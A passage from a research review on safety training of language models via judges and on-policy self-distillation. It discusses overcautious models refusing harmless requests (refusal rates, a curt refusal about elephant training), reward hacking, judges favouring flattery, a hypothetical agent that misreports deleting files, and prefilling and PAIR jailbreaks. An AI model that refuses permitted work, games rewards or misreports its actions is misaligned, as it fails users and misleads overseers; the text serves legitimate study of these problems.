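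One proposal was to change how much text NanoChat, a family of small language models, processed before each weight update. The original records contained no test of this change. The judge predicted a benefit of between 0.7 and 1.25 on its reward scale, but on new tasks the change scored about −1.46. With the fixed judge, the change grew from 30 to 79 per cent of the learner's NanoChat proposals by step 64. In the other run, the first recalibration of the judge included seven trials of the change, five of which did harm. The judge's score for the change dropped to −1.66, and by step 64 it made up 8 per cent of the learner's NanoChat proposals.

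Both runs began with a judge that usually picked the better of two proposals. Lin and colleagues continued training to step 128, with a fourth recalibration. By then the fixed judge picked the better proposal 37 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Of the proposals it rewarded, 55 per cent were below their group's true average, up from 18 per cent at step 16. The recalibrated judge stayed between 61 and 69 per cent accurate.

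The two learners were writing different proposals by this stage, so one set might have been harder to judge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same proposals from step 96 with both the old and the updated records. Accuracy was 46 per cent with the old records and 61 per cent with the updated ones, so the difference came from the records.

Fresh records can also mislead. When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the top-rated ones, the finished learner's proposals improved standard language models by an average of 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 17.1 when they tested the top-rated ones. Adding the same number of records from the original library, without recalibration, gave 14.8. In one case, a change to a model's attention mechanism happened to help in a random test. The judge began to rate it highly, and the change came to make up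 more than half the proposals for one family of models, where it did harm on average. Testing the top-rated proposals worked better because it caught errors that training was about to reinforce.

A judge can stay accurate without being updated as the learner changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a fixed judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using 25,600 answers from a small Qwen model in training. The judge's estimates stayed within about seven percentage points of the true rate on average, and its mean score never exceeded the model's true accuracy. However, the learner was small, and its answers could be checked against a key. Open-ended writing seems harder to judge. *EvoRS* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking increased even when the scoring criteria changed during training, but stayed lower when the whole reward system evolved automatically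 in response to failures in the model's current outputs.

Developers can therefore test a judge to decide when to refresh it, instead of following a timetable. They would sample the learner's latest outputs, get trusted scores for them and check whether the judge still ranks them correctly. A penalty for moving far from the starting model slows the drift, but as *Controllable AI* points out, it does not repair a stale or exploitable reward.

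### What must stay fixed

In the formula behind COACH, *V*, the learner's usual standard, changes as the learner does. The judge may also need new evidence to estimate *Q* for unfamiliar kinds of output. But the goal that defines a good outcome has to stay the same. Lin and colleagues kept adding results to their judge's records, and they always measured success by how well the resulting model predicted unseen text.

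*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that improves during training by sorting the learner's fresh outputs into good and bad according to its own scores. This takes little extra effort, but if the reward model already favours flattery, it may well label flattering outputs as good and train on them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead describes updating the judge on examples with human feedback before each new round of scoring, which gives people a chance to correct it.

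A judge that grades only on progress can let the learner stall short of the goal or drift away from it, even if it judges progress correctly. Suppose it compares an agent's reports about deleted files with the agent's own recent reports. At first, the judge praises the agent for admitting a deletion when asked, because that is better than its earlier denials. Later, nearly all the recent reports are such admissions, and the comparison can't show that an unprompted report would be better unless the agent happens to produce one. If the admissions then become slightly vaguer each week, each still looks normal next to the last. A percentile schedule has the same weakness, because its criterion falls when the learner gets worse.

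Training in groups removes the need for a judge that changes with the learner. The judge can score every report against complete candour, and subtracting the group's average will still favour the best attempt so far. In methods like COACH, a person gives feedback one step at a time and no average is subtracted, so the trainer has to keep both the learner's current level and the final goal in mind. Ho and colleagues' participants tracked the current level well, and their ratings of a dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. But they lost track of the final goal, which was for the dog to reach the house at the end of the path.

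A new version of a judge also needs checking before it replaces the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot-training system, EvoHIL, that uses a retrained judge only if it is accurate enough on examples it wasn't trained on. Another system, PEBBLE, rescores all its stored attempts whenever the judge changes, so the learner never trains on a mixture of old and new standards.

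Sometimes the scoring guide itself is at fault. In a third system, VeriFine, an AI agent edits the guide when the learner stops improving, and human experts settle the disagreements. On reasoning about driving, this raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. The guide changed a good deal, but people decided what it should measure rather than letting it follow the learner's recent habits.

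## Has feedback on a model's own outputs improved safety training?

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that feedback on a model's own outputs improves safety training, at least for small models learning to refuse harmful requests. Models that trained on their own answers usually became safer than models that imitated prepared refusals, and they lost less of their other abilities. But the results also depended on the choice of teacher, and in one study the method left a model safer but curt and much less helpful.

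### A safety judge made from the same model

The usual procedure is self-distillation, but the teacher gets a safety instruction instead of feedback on the student's attempt. The student answers a harmful or borderline request. The teacher, normally a copy of the same model with the instruction in its prompt, computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The deployed student doesn't have the instruction, so training has to build the caution into its weights.

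Many versions minimise

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

where *x* is the request, *c* the instruction and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> the student's answer before token *t*. Researchers call this order, with the student first, reverse KL. Forward KL puts the teacher first.

Suppose a user asks how to read a sister's diary without her noticing, and the student answers, "Sure, wait until she goes out and put it back afterwards." The teacher's instruction is to protect other people's privacy. With invented probabilities, the correction might look like this:

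| Word the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log of teacher over student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| wait | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| until | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Most of the correction applies to the word "Sure", because once an answer has started that way, even the teacher tends to continue it. Liu and colleagues limited the length of the answers they trained on for this reason. The update can also make a word the student didn't write more likely, such as the "I" in "I'd ask her first", whereas a pigeon's trainer can only reward what the pigeon does. In this respect the method is closer to DAgger, where an expert gives the right action for situations the learner reached on its own.

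### A smaller safety tax

The *safety tax* is the ability a model loses to safety training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The teacher's instructions were to refuse harmful requests without offering anything else, even a safer version, and to help with harmless requests without adding disclaimers.

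They compared this with two kinds of imitation. In SafeChain, the student copies safe answers from a 70-billion-weight model. In ThinkSafe, the student writes its own refusals once, with an instruction to refuse in its prompt, and then learns to reproduce the ones that pass a safety filter. The averages over the five models are:

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
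| Imitating a larger model (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Imitating its own stored refusals (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Token-by-token correction of fresh answers | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The safety score counts both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests against the model. The reasoning score covers mathematics, science and programming. The safety tax was 3.5 points with stored refusals and 0.4 points with fresh answers.

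The safety gain over ThinkSafe was largest for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 8.9 points, but was only 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-1.7B also became too cautious, refusing 20.8 per cent of one set of harmless requests, compared with 7.6 per cent after ThinkSafe.

Fu and colleagues also checked where in the responses the corrections fell, using 500 harmful requests and the smallest Qwen model. The gap between teacher and student was widest in the first ten tokens and had mostly faded after thirty. It was especially large at words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

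The method helped most against attacks on the opening of a response, as expected if it mainly corrects openings. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's response, here a sentence agreeing to help. After training with the method, this attack never worked on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. On the 1.5-billion-weight model it worked 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent after ThinkSafe. The method did less well against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until one version works. ThinkSafe gave better protection against PAIR on three of the five models.

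### Choosing the teacher's instruction

A teacher model for mathematics can be given the correct solution, but a teacher model for safety is given only an instruction, which may be a poor one. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) argues that developers must validate the extra information given to a safety teacher before distilling from the teacher.

Fu and colleagues propose a test called the *teacher flip rate*. They give the untrained model a set of harmful requests with and without the instruction, and count how often the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, using only 96 harmful requests. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, in per cent, were:

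| Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused after training (WildBenign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| Strict | 71.3 | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| Strict, with a list of forbidden alternatives | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |

In all three models, a higher flip rate went with less harmful behaviour after training. The correlation is perfect, but the three instructions came in the same order every time, so the result is close to a single ranking of three items, which would be right by chance one time in six. The experiment is good evidence that training with a weak instruction works poorly, but only limited evidence that the flip rate can identify the better of two strong instructions.

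In Fu and colleagues' detailed figures, needless refusals mostly rose along with the flip rate, although the paper says they did not. For Qwen3-1.7B, refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 8.8 and then 19.0 per cent. The flip rate can't detect this, because an instruction that made the model refuse everything would get the highest possible score. A better measure would also count how many good answers to harmless requests turn into refusals.

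### Safe, short and unhelpful

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found a more serious drawback. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images as well as text, with a teacher whose prompt contained a set of safety principles, called a constitution. Language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. On the BeaverTails-V test, the trained model won 65 per cent of the comparisons on safety but only 25 per cent on helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no change.

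The trained model's answers had also become shorter and more alike. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the techniques at length and explained why animal welfare groups condemn them. The trained model declined to answer, called the methods cruel and offered to talk about sanctuaries instead.

Self-distillation can fail in mathematics when the student learns shortcuts from the solution that only the teacher can see. Wen and colleagues looked for similar copying from the constitution but found that the student's answers shared very little of its wording. They attribute the problem to the teacher, which tends to give short, cautious answers when the constitution is in its prompt, and to reverse KL, which then narrows the student's answers further.

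For example, suppose the original model explains its refusals half the time, and the constitution cuts this to 2 per cent in the teacher. A student that never explains has a reverse KL of only 0.02, so training hardly penalises it for dropping explanations. Its forward KL would be infinite. Even so, the constitution accounts for 48 of the 50 percentage points lost in this example.

The evidence on reverse KL is mixed. When Wen and colleagues added forward KL at points where the teacher was uncertain, the helpfulness win rate recovered to 46 per cent, but the safety win rate fell to 51 per cent, about where the model had started. Fu and colleagues tested both directions on Qwen3-0.6B. Forward KL led to needless refusals 10.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for reverse KL and 6.4 per cent for an equal mixture. However, their instruction to the teacher ended "Respond with a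 brief, clear refusal only", and a model that gave curt answers would have done well on their tests of harmful requests. They didn't report the length or variety of the answers.

Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric account, in which safety and expressiveness are two directions in the model's space of possible answers. If the directions aren't at right angles, a push along one also moves the model along the other:

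$$\text{change in expressiveness}\;\approx\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\times\text{push away from unsafe answers}$$

Here ρ measures how the directions overlap. When ρ is zero, safety training doesn't change expressiveness. When ρ is −0.5, each unit of push reduces expressiveness by two thirds of a unit. The formula shows how a model could become terse without anyone asking it to, but it doesn't establish that ρ is negative in a real model.

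Their remedy has two stages. They first fine-tune the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, on two kinds of example. One kind pairs ordinary requests with the original model's answers, so that the teacher learns to keep its normal style while the constitution is present. The other kind uses safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these in its own words, and they sample the rewrites to match its usual length. The fine-tuned teacher then corrects the student's fresh answers in the usual way.

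| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the teacher's prompt, no preparation | 64.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO with a reward for safety and helpfulness | 63.8 | 50.7 |
| Teacher prepared without the constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Both stages | 77.8 | 81.3 |

The teacher prepared without the constitution did much less well, so the stronger models' answers can't account for the whole improvement. However, preparing the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two cut the safety win rate from 77.8 to 55.7 per cent. GRPO also scored higher for safety than the two-stage method on four of the other five tests, although on one of them it complied with only 52 per cent of the safe requests, against 95 per cent for the two-stage method.

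### Does the safety survive more training?

A model that refuses harmful requests may stop refusing them after further training on something else. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, needs no instruction. Its developers put rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral lessons into its pretraining data, and it is very safe but not very capable. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same size and had ordinary pretraining.

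The student wrote responses of up to 256 tokens to prompts from the teacher's safety material, and training pulled its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also trained on ordinary instruction data to protect its general ability. In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote the responses instead. Shang and colleagues then trained every model for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after this training, averaged over four test sets.

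| Safety training | Attacks that succeed before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety-pretrained model itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Student, own responses, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
| Student, SafeLM's responses, SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
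| Student, own responses, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics training, every version looked safe. Afterwards, the student trained with SafeLM's feedback on its own responses was much safer than the other students, and it had kept its general ability. The student trained on SafeLM's responses did slightly worse overall than one with ordinary safety training. It did worse on two of the four test sets and better on the other two, so the overall difference could be noise. The gap between 5.2 and 15.5 per cent is much less likely to be noise, since it appears on all four.

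Fresh responses weren't enough by themselves, because the student whose teacher had only ordinary safety training ended up at 15.8 per cent. This comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of where the responses came from, since the off-policy version used forward KL and the on-policy version used reverse KL.

The advantage was smaller when SafeLM taught larger models from another family. After Llama-3.2-3B was trained further on GSM8K, attacks on it succeeded 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent with ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9 and 16.7 per cent. Deliberately adding harmful examples to the later training data also weakened the protection. When they made up a tenth of the data, attacks on the SmolLM2 student succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent with ordinary safety training. When they made up a fifth or more,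 the advantage disappeared, although SafeLM itself held up much better.

Resistance to later training is a sign of lock-in, though here it is desirable. *RL's Razor* may help explain why the student kept its old skills, since learning from its own outputs tends to keep a model near its starting point, but it doesn't explain why the new caution should last.

### Own answers, detailed feedback or a good teacher?

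The methods combine several changes, and most comparisons alter more than one. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, come closest to testing the value of detailed feedback. They put a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt and trained three models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One of their baselines was GRPO with a reward model that judged answers against the policy. Its learner also trained on its own fresh answers, but got one score for each. The averages over the three models, in per cent, are:

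| Training | Harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 94.3 | 40.1 |
| Imitating safe demonstrations | 5.8 | 78.3 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, one score per answer | 5.5 | 82.5 | 39.8 |
| PolicyAlign, feedback on every token | 4.9 | 89.7 | 40.5 |

GRPO preserved general ability almost as well as PolicyAlign, while imitation lost nearly five points. This suggests that training on the model's own answers preserves general ability even when the feedback is a single number. The token-level teacher had its clearest advantage on harmless requests that look dangerous. But a reward model and a teacher can disagree about the same answer, so the difference may come from the source of the feedback as well as its level of detail.

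The safety advantage also depended on which requests were used for training. PolicyAlign selects those where the policy changes the model's answer most. With this selection, one set of jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 12.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent when requests were chosen at random and 13.7 per cent after imitation. Selection made little difference to how many harmless requests the model answered.

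Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, varied which tokens the feedback covers. Their teacher gets no safety instruction. They make it refuse nearly everything by adding a fixed pattern, which they call a refusal direction, to the model's internal activity. A model that copied this teacher completely would also refuse nearly everything, so they limit the correction to 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". On four models, correcting the whole vocabulary instead lowered the average score in mathematics and programming by 0.4 to 3.9 points.

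Choosing the wrong tokens did far more harm. When Li and colleagues compiled the list from answers by a model without the added pattern, the list mostly contained line breaks. Llama-3-8B then learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the success rate of attacks on one test rose from 1 to 75 per cent.

The main comparisons vary these factors as follows:

| Comparison | Source of the answers | Detail of the feedback | Teacher or judge |
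|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: fresh answers or stored refusals | Changes | Changes | Similar |
| Shang and colleagues: student's responses or SafeLM's | Changes | Similar, but the order of the KL changes | Same |
| Shang and colleagues: SafeLM or an ordinary teacher | Same | Same | Changes |
| Wu and colleagues: PolicyAlign or GRPO | Same | Changes | Changes |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of the teacher, because Shang and colleagues changed only the teacher. The evidence for using the model's own answers is good but not consistent. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a teacher prepared by ordinary supervised training, without the constitution, scored 69.4 on a visual mathematics test. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.1 after it was distilled from that teacher using Qwen3-VL-4B's own answers.

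Two inexpensive experiments would separate the effects of the remaining factors. Researchers could test the value of detail by adding up the teacher's corrections over each answer and giving every token the total, which keeps the answers and the teacher the same. They could test the value of fresh answers by applying the same token-by-token corrections to answers the student wrote before training began.

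### Small models and narrow tests

The largest model in these studies had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the systems most people use. In Fu and colleagues' results, the safety advantage over ThinkSafe was smaller on the two largest models, partly because Qwen3-8B was already close to the maximum score. Self-distillation also needs a model that can already behave cautiously when told to.

Software did nearly all the grading. Fu and colleagues used the same safety classifier, Llama Guard, to measure the flip rates, filter ThinkSafe's refusals and count harmful answers at the end. If Llama Guard tends to accept some kind of harmful answer, the final count will miss the problem too. In Wen and colleagues' study, two language models decided which answers were more helpful, so the reported loss of helpfulness also depends on those models' preferences.

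The tests mostly measure whether a model refuses. Refusals are unusually easy to correct because they tend to begin in a few recognisable ways. When an agent deletes a file and then reports success, its report doesn't start with a telltale "Sure", and the misleading sentence may come after hours of good work. A teacher instructed to disclose every mistake might still catch that sentence, but these experiments don't measure how often.

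Only Shang and colleagues tested whether the safety lasted through further training, mostly with a single pass through school mathematics. The other methods might hold up as well, or they might wear off as quickly as ordinary safety training, which also looked fine before the mathematics training. Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment is another reason for caution, because a model can pass general tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier bad training. Repeating the tests after several kinds of later training, and in agent tasks as well as chat, would require few resources compared with the training.
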